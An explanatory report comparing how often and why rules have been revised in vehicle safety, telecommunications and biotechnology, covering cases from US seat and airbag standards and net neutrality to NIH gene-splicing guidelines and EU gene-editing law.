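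The next change came in June 2026, when NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) deleted a requirement for seats in school buses built before October 2011, which could not apply to any new bus. Nobody had commented on the proposal. The agency labelled the rule a deregulatory action under a 2025 executive order. It would look like a revision in a count of published changes, but it was not a substantive amendment. The 373 newton-metre strength requirement was still in force after 59 years.

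### Seat belts and airbags

Standard No. 208, on protecting occupants in a crash, dates from the same month as No. 207 and has changed far more often. At first it required only seat belts. Most people did not wear them, so in 1970 the transport department added a requirement for restraints that work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags or automatic belts.

Carmakers could comply in the meantime by fitting an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974, within about a year of the first interlock cars going on sale, Congress banned the government from requiring it. The deadline for automatic restraints slipped, and in 1976 President Ford's transport secretary, William Coleman, suspended that requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor under President Carter, Brock Adams,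 brought it back in 1977, to be phased in from the 1982 model year.

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, when the car industry was in serious financial trouble. His transport department began reconsidering the requirement within weeks and rescinded it that October. The department reasoned that carmakers now planned to meet the rule with automatic belts in about 99% of cars, that owners could detach these belts, and that the safety benefit no longer justified the cost.

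Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a rule, just as it must for issuing one. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the department should at least have considered requiring airbags. Five of them also found that the department had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, said that a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule. By then, over about 60 notices, the requirement had been, in the Court's words, "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again".

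The ruling sent the question back to the department, and in 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole reinstated the requirement with a phase-in from the 1987 model year. She would have dropped it if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws by 1989, but they did not. Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. In December 1991, Congress passed a transport act that required airbags in both front seats of all new cars from the 1998 model year. By the time it passed, buyers had begun to want airbags and carmakers were advertising them.

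Airbags then began to kill some children in the front passenger seat, and some short adults sitting close to the steering wheel, in minor crashes. Manufacturers had built the airbags to inflate with great force because NHTSA's main test used an adult male dummy with no seat belt. In 1997 the agency let carmakers reduce the force. Congress ordered a fuller fix in 1998, NHTSA issued the rule in 2000, and between 2003 and 2006 carmakers phased in airbags that adjust to the occupant. This was much quicker than the original fight, perhaps because the harm was easy to trace to the airbags and the industry wanted permission to change them.

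### Rear cameras and headlights

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a New York paediatrician, reversed his car over his two-year-old son, Cameron, whom he could not see. He and other parents lobbied for a law, and in February 2008 President George W. Bush signed an act named after Cameron. It required the transport department to expand the area that drivers must be able to see behind them, with a final rule due within three years. The change would amend Standard No. 111, which had covered mirrors since 1967.

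NHTSA proposed requiring backup cameras in December 2010. It estimated that reversing vehicles killed about 210 people a year, nearly a third of them under five, and that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. The department then used a provision in the act to extend its deadline several times. In 2013, safety groups and parents, including Gulbransen, sued. The department issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case. Carmakers had until May 2018 to put a camera in every new car, though many models already had one when the rule was issued.

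Standard No. 108, on lights, kept carmakers from selling a safety device called the adaptive headlight, which keeps the high beam on and dims only the part that would dazzle other drivers. Drivers in Europe already had such headlights, but the American standard set separate limits for low and high beams and did not allow a combination. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013. NHTSA proposed one in 2018, Congress ordered it to finish in the infrastructure act of 2021, and the rule came out in February 2022. The agency wrote its own glare tests instead of accepting the European ones, so manufacturers could not automatically use the headlights they sold abroad.

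The change Toyota petitioned for took almost nine years, even though it was uncontroversial. A large manufacturer wanted it, drivers would benefit and nobody would be forced to buy anything. Industry opposition therefore cannot be the whole reason for slow revision, although it probably explains much of the delay over airbags.

### Missed deadlines

Congress often sets deadlines for new car standards, and the transport department often misses them. In 2012 Congress required a rule on warnings for unbelted back-seat passengers by October 2015, but NHTSA didn't issue it until around the start of 2025. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2022 that NHTSA had missed deadlines for most of the mandated rules GAO examined, and recommended better scheduling and project management. The transport department's inspector general has also criticised slow rulemaking.

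Petitioners wait even longer relative to the legal limit. In March 2016 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked for warnings telling parents not to seat a child behind an occupied front seat. The statute allows 120 days for an answer, but NHTSA took more than eight years, denying the request in July 2024.

An agency that misses a deadline faces few consequences. A court can order it to act, but only after somebody sues, as the parents did over rear cameras. Research for a rule also takes time, and NHTSA has to choose among projects. In 1979 it dropped the seat proposal explicitly to put its limited resources into rules with larger safety benefits. A statutory deadline still has some effect. Seats had been off the agency's regulatory agenda since 2004, and it returned to them with a formal notice only after Congress ordered one.

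### Cars without drivers

Many federal standards assume that a person is driving, and use terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" that don't apply to a vehicle without manual controls. This is another case of drift, but here NHTSA tried to act before many such vehicles were on sale. It asked the public about the problem in 2018, published a proposal in March 2020 and issued a final rule in March 2022.

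NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) revised terms in the 200-series standards to suit vehicles with and without a driver, while keeping the level of protection the same. In a car with no controls, the person in the front left seat must now get the same protection as a front right passenger. Vehicles that carry only goods no longer have to meet two windscreen standards, because they have no occupants to protect. The agency dropped a proposal to stop automated cars from moving with a child behind the steering wheel, saying it wanted to know more about the risk first.

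The rule covers only forward-facing seats because NHTSA was still studying other layouts. The agency received 45 relevant comments, and many critics called the work premature. It estimated that leaving out manual controls would save about $995 per vehicle. At a 3% discount rate, its estimate of total savings in 2050 ranges from about $60 million if such vehicles make up 1% of new sales to $2.5 billion if they make up 31%. Revising a rule this early avoids blocking a product, but regulators have to guess what the product will look like.

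The 2022 rule left other obstacles in place, including standards on gear selectors and windscreen wipers. Companies can ask for exemptions, as the delivery company Nuro did in 2018 for a small vehicle without mirrors or a conventional windscreen. NHTSA granted that request in 2020. But the main exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, and a 2017 bill to raise the cap passed the House but stalled in the Senate. In April 2025 the department opened a separate exemption scheme, previously for imported vehicles, to American-built ones. In September 2025 it announced plans to propose changes in 2026 for vehicles without manual controls, covering the standards on gear selection, windscreen clearing and wiping, and lights.

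NHTSA has been quicker to revise its June 2021 order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance. By mid-2025 it had amended the order three times, most recently to cut reporting of minor crashes. The order binds companies, but it was much easier to change than a standard because it did not go through the notice-and-comment process that standards require.

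### When each rule first changed

The date of the first substantive amendment is a poor guide to how quickly car rules keep up with technology. Three of the four American standards below first changed because the government extended them to more types of vehicle. It extended Standard No. 108 within the standard's first year, but did not allow adaptive headlights until 2022. Standard No. 111 did not cover cameras until 47 years after it was adopted, and the strength figure in No. 207 has never changed. The table includes the two British acts because each was the main rule on road locomotives in its time.

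| Rule | Adopted | First substantive amendment | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Act (Britain) | 1861 | 1865 | 4 | Campaigning over daytime bans on traction engines |
| Locomotives Act, the red flag law (Britain) | 1865 | 1878 | 13 | Pressure from engine makers and farmers, after a committee report |
| No. 207, seats (US) | 1967 | 1971 | 4 | Extension to trucks and buses |
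| No. 208, occupant protection (US) | 1967 | 1970 | 3 | Low use of seat belts |
| No. 111, mirrors and rear visibility (US) | 1967 | 1976 | 9 | Extension to trucks, buses and motorcycles |
| No. 108, lights (US) | 1967 | 1967 | Under 1 | Extension from large vehicles to cars |

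## How often have telecommunications rules been revised, and what prompted it?

In the United States, Congress left the core of its telephone law unchanged for 62 years, but the agency that applies it has adopted, repealed and restored the same internet rules within 14 years. The European Union has rewritten its telecoms law every eight or nine years.

### From 1934 to 1996

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate telephones, telegraphs and radio. Congress borrowed the scheme from railway and public utility regulation, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re MCP No. 185* (6th Cir. 2025). Telephone companies became "common carriers", which had to serve customers without discrimination and at reasonable prices. In practice, these rules applied mostly to AT&T, which ran the long-distance network and most local service as a regulated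 monopoly.

Congress first amended the act in 1936. It dropped a requirement to share radio licences equally among five zones of the country, which had left thinly populated states short of stations. In 1984 it added a chapter on cable television. The telephone provisions stayed much as they were, and the industry changed through decisions by the FCC, the courts and the Justice Department.

One early dispute concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto a telephone mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the call. AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' equipment, and the FCC backed it until a federal appeals court ruled against both in 1956. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. This opened the network to answering machines, fax machines and modems.

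Competition in long-distance calls began with a small exception. In 1969 the FCC let MCI build a private microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. MCI then began selling ordinary long-distance calls, and the FCC ordered it to stop. In 1977 an appeals court sided with MCI because the FCC had never decided that AT&T should have a monopoly. In 1980 the FCC separated "basic" services, which carry a customer's message unchanged, from "enhanced" services, which process it, and exempted enhanced services from common-carrier duties.

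The biggest change came from an antitrust lawsuit. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells. The settlement barred the Baby Bells from most long-distance service. Federal judge Harold Greene oversaw the settlement and ruled on their requests for exceptions, so for 12 years he set much of the country's telephone policy.

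The FCC's power to revise the rules had limits. The Communications Act of 1934 required carriers to file their prices with the agency, but allowed the agency to "modify" that requirement. The FCC excused AT&T's long-distance competitors from filing at all. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the power to modify covers only moderate changes, and that the FCC had gone too far.

Congress had been trying to rewrite the act since the 1970s. A 1976 bill to protect AT&T's monopoly failed, and so did several broader ones. In 1994 the House passed a reform almost unanimously, but it died in the Senate. By then the Baby Bells wanted Congress to let them sell long-distance calls, while long-distance and cable companies wanted permission to sell local service, which many states still reserved for the local monopoly. Many legislators also wanted to take telephone policy back from Judge Greene.

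The Telecommunications Act of 1996 passed the House by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. It replaced the restrictions in the 1982 settlement and let the Baby Bells offer long-distance service if they first opened their networks to rivals. It also kept the FCC's 1980 distinction under new names, and that distinction later became central to the dispute over internet rules.

### Net neutrality

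Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular sites. Whether the FCC can require this depends on which of two categories in the 1996 act broadband falls into. A "telecommunications service" sends information of the customer's choosing without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability for acquiring, storing or processing information, and the FCC has little power over its provider. Broadband has features of both, because a provider carries data but also does some processing, such as turning web addresses into the numbers computers use.

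The FCC at first treated broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that choice for cable companies. The Court found the law's wording ambiguous and, under the *Chevron* doctrine, deferred to the agency's reasonable reading rather than deciding which category was correct. It also held that the FCC could change its position if it gave adequate reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). The FCC later changed its position three times.

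| Date | Step | Time since previous step | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | FCC bans blocking and unreasonable discrimination | | An April 2010 court defeat over its earlier, informal principles |
| January 2014 | Appeals court vacates most of the rules | 3 years 1 month | Lawsuit by Verizon |
| February 2015 | FCC reclassifies broadband and adopts stronger rules | 1 year 1 month | The 2014 defeat, and pressure from President Obama |
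| December 2017 | FCC repeals the 2015 rules | 2 years 10 months | Change of president |
| April 2024 | FCC restores them | 6 years 4 months | Change of president, then a new FCC majority |
| January 2025 | Appeals court vacates the restored rules | 8 months | Industry lawsuit, after the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* |

The earlier defeat involved Comcast, a cable company that had blocked some file-sharing traffic. The FCC ordered it to stop in 2008, relying on principles the agency had published in 2005 but never turned into rules. A court vacated the order because no statute gave the FCC that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate* (2021). The FCC then adopted formal rules but kept classifying broadband as an information service. In 2014 the same court held that the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on companies it had chosen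 not to treat as common carriers, but it upheld the requirement that they disclose how they managed their networks.

After that ruling, the FCC had to reclassify broadband if it wanted strong rules. Obama publicly urged it to do so in November 2014, and the commissioners voted three to two for reclassification three months later. The rules took effect on 12 June 2015. The commission voted to repeal them in 2017, also by three to two, and they ended on 11 June 2018. The appeals court upheld the 2015 order and later most of the 2017 repeal, because under *Chevron* both were permissible readings of the same statute.

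The 2024 restoration took longer partly because the FCC lacked a Democratic majority for most of President Biden's first three years. The Senate did not confirm a fifth commissioner, Anna Gomez, until September 2023, and the FCC restored the rules seven months after she joined.

Congress could have settled the question by amending the definitions. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal, but the House did not take up the measure. In 2019 the House voted 232 to 190 to restore the 2015 rules, but the Senate did not act. Because neither measure passed both chambers, three votes on the five-member commission were still enough to change the rules, and each new president could eventually appoint a majority. This is probably the main reason the rules changed so often.

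The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, and the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* two months later. USTelecom, a trade group whose members include AT&T and Verizon, had challenged the rules in court, as Bowman (2025) reported for NPR. The Sixth Circuit suspended them that August. In January 2025 it held that the best reading of the 1996 act makes broadband an information service, and wrote that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". To restore the rules, a future FCC would need Congress to change the definitions or another court to read them differently.

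The 2024 net neutrality rules never took effect, but their text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 8 August 2025, when the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2025) removed it. A count of rules based only on the code would therefore have included them. On the day of the removal, groups that had defended the rules announced that they would not go to the Supreme Court, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). Net neutrality laws in California and several other states still apply.

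### Section 230 and the robocall law

Section 230, part of the 1996 act, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1995 a New York court had treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress wanted companies to be able to remove offensive material without taking on that liability.

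In 1998 Congress amended Section 230 to require online services to tell customers about parental controls, but it did not narrow the law's liability shield until 2018. That change was aimed at Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried advertisements for sex with trafficked children. Three victims sued Backpage, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims. Senate investigators then reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. The 2018 law, which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2, opened websites to more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

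The amendment may have mattered less than its supporters suggested. Federal agents used existing powers to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the amendment into law. In 2021, Congress's auditors found that federal prosecutors had charged the new crime the law created in only one case.

Courts have also changed the reach of Section 230. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over videos that its own algorithm had recommended to a child. Congress wrote the provision for message boards, before such algorithms were common, so the ruling partly corrected the drift between the law and the technology.

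The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that companies make with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Telemarketers in 1991 used such machines to call numbers at random, which sometimes tied up emergency lines.

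Companies later switched to dialling from stored lists of customers, and the courts disagreed about whether the equipment they used counted as an autodialer. If the words about a number generator apply only to "produce", any equipment that stores and dials numbers is an autodialer, arguably including an ordinary smartphone. If they also apply to "store", most modern systems are not covered. The FCC interpreted the definition broadly from 2003, but in 2018 an appeals court rejected its latest interpretation.

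The Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in April 2021, in a case that Noah Duguid brought against Facebook. Duguid had no Facebook account but kept receiving texts about attempts to log in to one. Congress had amended other parts of the act several times, starting in 1992, when it let the FCC exempt calls that cost mobile phone users nothing to receive, but it had left the definition of an autodialer alone for 30 years. The ruling freed many companies from the autodialer restrictions without any change to the act's text, though the separate limits on recorded voices remained.

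### Europe's regular rewrites

The EU adopted a common framework for telecoms in 2002, mainly through directives. National regulators had to examine each market and impose duties on companies that dominated it, such as letting rivals use their networks. Parliament and the Council amended the framework in November 2009. The negotiations went to conciliation because Parliament wanted safeguards for people whom governments might cut off from the internet for illegal downloading. In December 2018 the European Electronic Communications Code replaced the main directives. It encouraged investment in fast networks and extended some duties to messaging apps.

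The European Commission proposed the next rewrite, the Digital Networks Act, on 21 January 2026. It would repeal the 2018 code and amend the EU's net neutrality rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission dropped an earlier idea to make large online platforms pay "network fees" to telecoms companies, Agence Europe reported in *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of "network fees"*.

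The proposal was still in its first reading in late October 2026. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Digital Networks Act* that several governments objected at a June meeting that it centralised too much power, and asked for more time. In October Michał Kobosko, the member leading Parliament's work on the law, put forward a draft report. Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, argues on a technology industry group's website that Kobosko's draft would bring back network fees. Mobile operators want the EU to withdraw overlapping net neutrality rules, while consumer groups want those rules left unchanged, according to Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*. Even if the law passes early in 2027, it will come more than eight years after the code.

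Scheduled reviews explain some of this regularity. The 2002 framework required the Commission to report by July 2006 on how the framework was working. The Commission published its review in June 2006 and proposed amendments in November 2007. The 2018 code set a review deadline of 21 December 2025, one month before the Commission presented the Digital Networks Act. However, the Commission had already published a white paper on the reform in February 2024, so the deadline alone did not start the process.

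Reviews of technology rules do not always lead to revisions. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the EU's net neutrality rules in November 2015 and told the Commission to review them every four years. The Commission reported in 2019 and 2023 and proposed no changes either time. The European rules stayed the same while the American ones were repealed, restored and vacated.

The EU's procedure probably explains this stability better than its review clauses do. Parliament and the Council must both agree to any change, so no single election can reverse a law. In the United States, the 1996 act also requires the FCC to review its telephone rules every two years, but those reviews did not prevent the reversals on net neutrality. The EU's review clauses seem to influence when the Commission makes a proposal.

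### Deleting old rules

In March 2025 the FCC began a campaign called "Delete, Delete, Delete" to remove obsolete rules. It mostly used direct final rules, which an adverse comment can stop. By March 2026, after seven rounds, it had removed about 1,274 provisions, totaling 149,566 words on more than 338 pages, according to the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2026).

The total of 1,274 counts individual "rules and requirements" in the early rounds but whole provisions in the later ones. The second round, for instance, covered 71 provisions, which the FCC also counted as 98 "rules and requirements", and the total uses the larger figure. The seven rounds add up to 966, so the other 308 must have come from separate orders.

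Most of these rules had stopped mattering long before the FCC deleted them. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, FCC chairman Carr (2025) described the first phase as removing "deadwood", meaning rules that courts had overturned or events had made obsolete. The FCC deleted rules on analogue cable receivers and old cordless phones, and spectrum-auction payment rules that it had not used since 1997. It also removed four sections on competition between local telephone companies, about 25 years after a court vacated all or most of each one. Few of these deletions count as substantive amendments, because they did not change what anyone had to do. They show that a rule can lose its effect decades before anyone edits its text, which is another reason to be careful with the health department's figure of 85% unedited regulations.

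In January 2026 the FCC withdrew 11 of its rule deletions, ten of which concerned marine radio, because they had drawn adverse comments or needed fuller consultation (FCC, *Delete, Delete, Delete; Withdrawal*, 2026). Commissioner Gomez accepted the removal of plainly obsolete provisions but objected to deleting substantive rules without the consultation that the FCC had held when it adopted them (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026).

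Larger changes have come separately. On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the 39% limit on the share of the national television audience that one owner's stations may reach. It replaced the limit with case-by-case review (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Formally Erases Congressionally-Mandated National TV Reach Cap*). Congress had set the limit at 39% in 2004 after the FCC tried to raise it to 45%, and opponents of the repeal argue that only Congress can remove it.

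### When each rule first changed

The table separates Section 230's liability shield from the section as a whole, and the definition of an autodialer from the rest of the robocall law. Congress amended each law within three years but left its most disputed part unchanged for decades.

| Rule | Adopted | First substantive amendment | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act (US) | June 1934 | June 1936 | 2.0 | Regional radio quotas that left some states short of stations |
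| Robocall law (US) | December 1991 | October 1992 | 0.9 | Restrictions that also covered calls free to the recipient |
| Autodialer definition in the robocall law (US) | December 1991 | None; Supreme Court narrowed its reach in April 2021 | 29.3 to the ruling | Lawsuit against Facebook |
| Section 230 as a whole (US) | February 1996 | October 1998 | 2.7 | Concern about children online |
| Section 230's liability shield (US) | February 1996 | April 2018 | 22.2 | Sex trafficking advertisements on Backpage |
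| Net neutrality rules of 2010 (US) | December 2010 | January 2014 (vacatur) | 3.1 | Lawsuit by Verizon |
| Net neutrality rules of 2015 (US) | February 2015 | December 2017 (repeal) | 2.8 | Change of president |
| Net neutrality rules of 2024 (US) | April 2024 | January 2025 (vacatur) | 0.7 | Industry lawsuit |
| Telecoms framework (EU) | March 2002 | November 2009 | 7.7 | Scheduled review |
| Net neutrality rules (EU) | November 2015 | None by October 2026 | More than 10.9 | Amendment proposed in January 2026 |
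| Electronic Communications Code (EU) | December 2018 | December 2022 | 4.0 | A new cybersecurity law that replaced its security provisions |

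## How often have biotechnology rules been revised, and what prompted it?

From 1979 to 1982, the US National Institutes of Health revised its safety rules on gene splicing about every three months. Britain has kept its 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory since 1990, even though its regulator wants to extend it. Rules on genetically modified crops have changed at speeds between these two. These histories only partly support the idea that rules change fastest where experts are allowed to rewrite them and slowest where the public is divided.

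### Gene splicing in American laboratories

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different species, usually by putting a foreign gene into a bacterium that copies it as it divides. In the early 1970s some of the scientists doing this worried that they might accidentally create a new germ, because the bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. In 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued guidelines based on the agreement.

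The guidelines set a containment level for each kind of experiment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four physical levels, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that they would probably die outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few experiments.

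These guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, but they were neither a statute nor a regulation. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Companies could legally ignore them, though most complied. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on guidelines partly because they were easier to revise than regulations, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

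The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were hard to revise at first. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalled that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them, and opponents of the research focused their attacks on procedure. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff tried to block an NIH safety experiment and lost in March 1978. NIH published draft revisions in September 1977 and July 1978, held hearings on both, and issued new guidelines in December 1978.

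The case for loosening the 1976 guidelines rested mainly on *E. coli* K-12, a strain of bacteria that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and that about 80% of experiments used. Molecular biologists had written the guidelines, and Fredrickson later regretted that they had not consulted specialists in infection. In June 1977 such specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH also paid for direct tests, in which its scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Researchers could also point to years of experiments without a known accident. That record alone could not rule out a rare accident, but the Falmouth review and the mouse tests addressed the kind people feared.

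The December 1978 guidelines lowered most containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and created a process through which anyone could propose further changes. NIH published each proposal in the Federal Register at least 30 days before a meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which discussed it in public and voted. An NIH official then made the final decision. The committee had begun as a panel of scientists, but the 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with knowledge of subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

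NIH published 13 more notices of changes by August 1982. In January 1980 it relaxed containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work almost entirely, after representatives of university safety committees wrote to request this. Also in 1981, two prominent biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

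Congress came close to replacing this system with a statute. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, but members disagreed about penalties and about whether towns could set stricter rules, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber. If one had passed with the 1976 containment levels in its text, NIH would have needed Congress's consent each time it later relaxed them.

The guidelines have continued to change, though less often. NIH (1996) lists a full version from 1994 and four amendments by early 1996. The definition of recombinant DNA changed more slowly. It still had its 1976 wording in 1990 (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991), and NIH did not extend the guidelines to synthetic DNA until 2012. NIH (2019) dropped a requirement to register human gene therapy trials with the agency because other regulators already collected the information. NIH (2024)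 added requirements for work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than normal inheritance. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The comment period closed on 19 October.

### Modified crops in the United States

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a policy statement that does not directly bind companies. It stated that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology and divided the work among the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but kept the same division of work.

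The agriculture department issued the binding rule for crops in June 1987. Congress had given the department power over plant pests, so the rule covered any organism engineered using DNA from a plant pest. That included nearly every early modified crop, because developers usually inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants.

The department loosened the rule several times in its first decade. In April 1988 it waived permits for moving plant-pest genes between states in certain harmless laboratory microbes, including E. coli K-12. In 1993 it let developers of some familiar crops notify it of field trials instead of applying for permits. It also let companies petition to have a crop declared "nonregulated" so they could sell it freely. In 1997 it extended the notification option to most plants.

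The plant-pest test stayed the same while engineers found ways around it. A "gene gun" can shoot DNA into plant cells without *Agrobacterium*. In 2011 the department confirmed that a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass made this way by Scotts, a garden products company, fell outside its rule. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that its developer had edited with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to brown more slowly. Two plants with the same new trait could therefore have different permit requirements, depending on how their developers had made them. This drift benefited developers who avoided plant-pest DNA.

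The department spent nearly 15 years on proposals to replace the rule, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). Traces of an unapproved modified rice turned up in the American food supply in 2006, and Congress told the department in 2008 to act on the lessons, but these events did little to speed the work. The department proposed a new rule in October 2008 and withdrew it in 2015. It proposed another in January 2017 and withdrew it within the year. Its third proposal, from 2019, became final in May 2020. The final rule exempted plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced, and it assessed other plants by their traits instead of by the presence of plant-pest DNA.

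The new rule lasted four and a half years. Farm and public-interest groups sued in 2021, arguing that the department had in effect abandoned oversight. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato, in California, vacated the rule as arbitrary and capricious (Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024)). But he rejected the groups' claim that the law required the department to use its powers over noxious weeds, finding that the statute left this to the department's discretion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal District Judge Vacates Key Provisions of US Department of Agriculture*.

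The vacatur restored the pre-2020 rule and ended the exemption for changes that breeders could make conventionally. APHIS, the department's plant health agency, restarted permits on 8 January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March, and it honoured the decisions it had already made under the 2020 rule, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The old system was still running on 9 November 2026, when the agency asked for comments on a company's petition to deregulate a modified corn (Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). The petition follows a 1993 procedure for exempting products from a 1987 test.

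### Modified and gene-edited crops in Europe

The EU's first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms dates from April 1990. A company applied in one member state, and if other governments objected, the governments voted on the application. In April 1994 the Commission simplified the information applicants had to provide about plants. It needed only a committee of national officials to make this change, because the requirements were in an annex.

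The EU had much more trouble approving modified crops than updating the annexes. Modified soya began arriving from America in 1996, the year Britain admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, and many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food. In 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no amendment to the directive required this pause.

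In March 2001 the EU replaced the directive with a stricter one, which limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops. The freeze ended only after two further laws, in September 2003, set the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded. Governments still disagreed about cultivation, so in 2015 the EU gave up looking for a common position and let each country ban the growing of a modified crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to prove it dangerous. Seventeen member states, and regions of two others, used the opt-out within months.

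In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice extended the 2001 directive to gene editing, which hardly existed when the EU adopted the directive. Scientists described CRISPR as an editing tool only in 2012. The directive exempts plants bred by mutagenesis, which traditionally meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and looking for useful mutations. Gene editing also produces mutations, but at chosen places in the genome. French farm groups argued that it should not share the exemption, and the court agreed, holding that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same approval as any other genetically modified crop.

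The Commission studied the problem, reported in 2021 and proposed a law in July 2023. Council adopted its position on 21 April 2026 and Parliament approved it on 17 June (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The new regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, which are equivalent to conventional varieties, take a simplified route, while category 2 plants remain under an adapted version of the old rules. Countries may still ban the growing of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may use neither kind. Gene-edited animals and microorganisms still have no route of their own (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2024). The rules will apply from 2028, two years after the regulation enters into force.

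Thirty food and farming organisations welcomed the end of more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). That count must start with the argument around the court case. The main official reasons for the new rules were economic. Governments wanted better food security, less dependence on imports and fair competition for European producers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Critics argued in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

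### Embryo research in Britain

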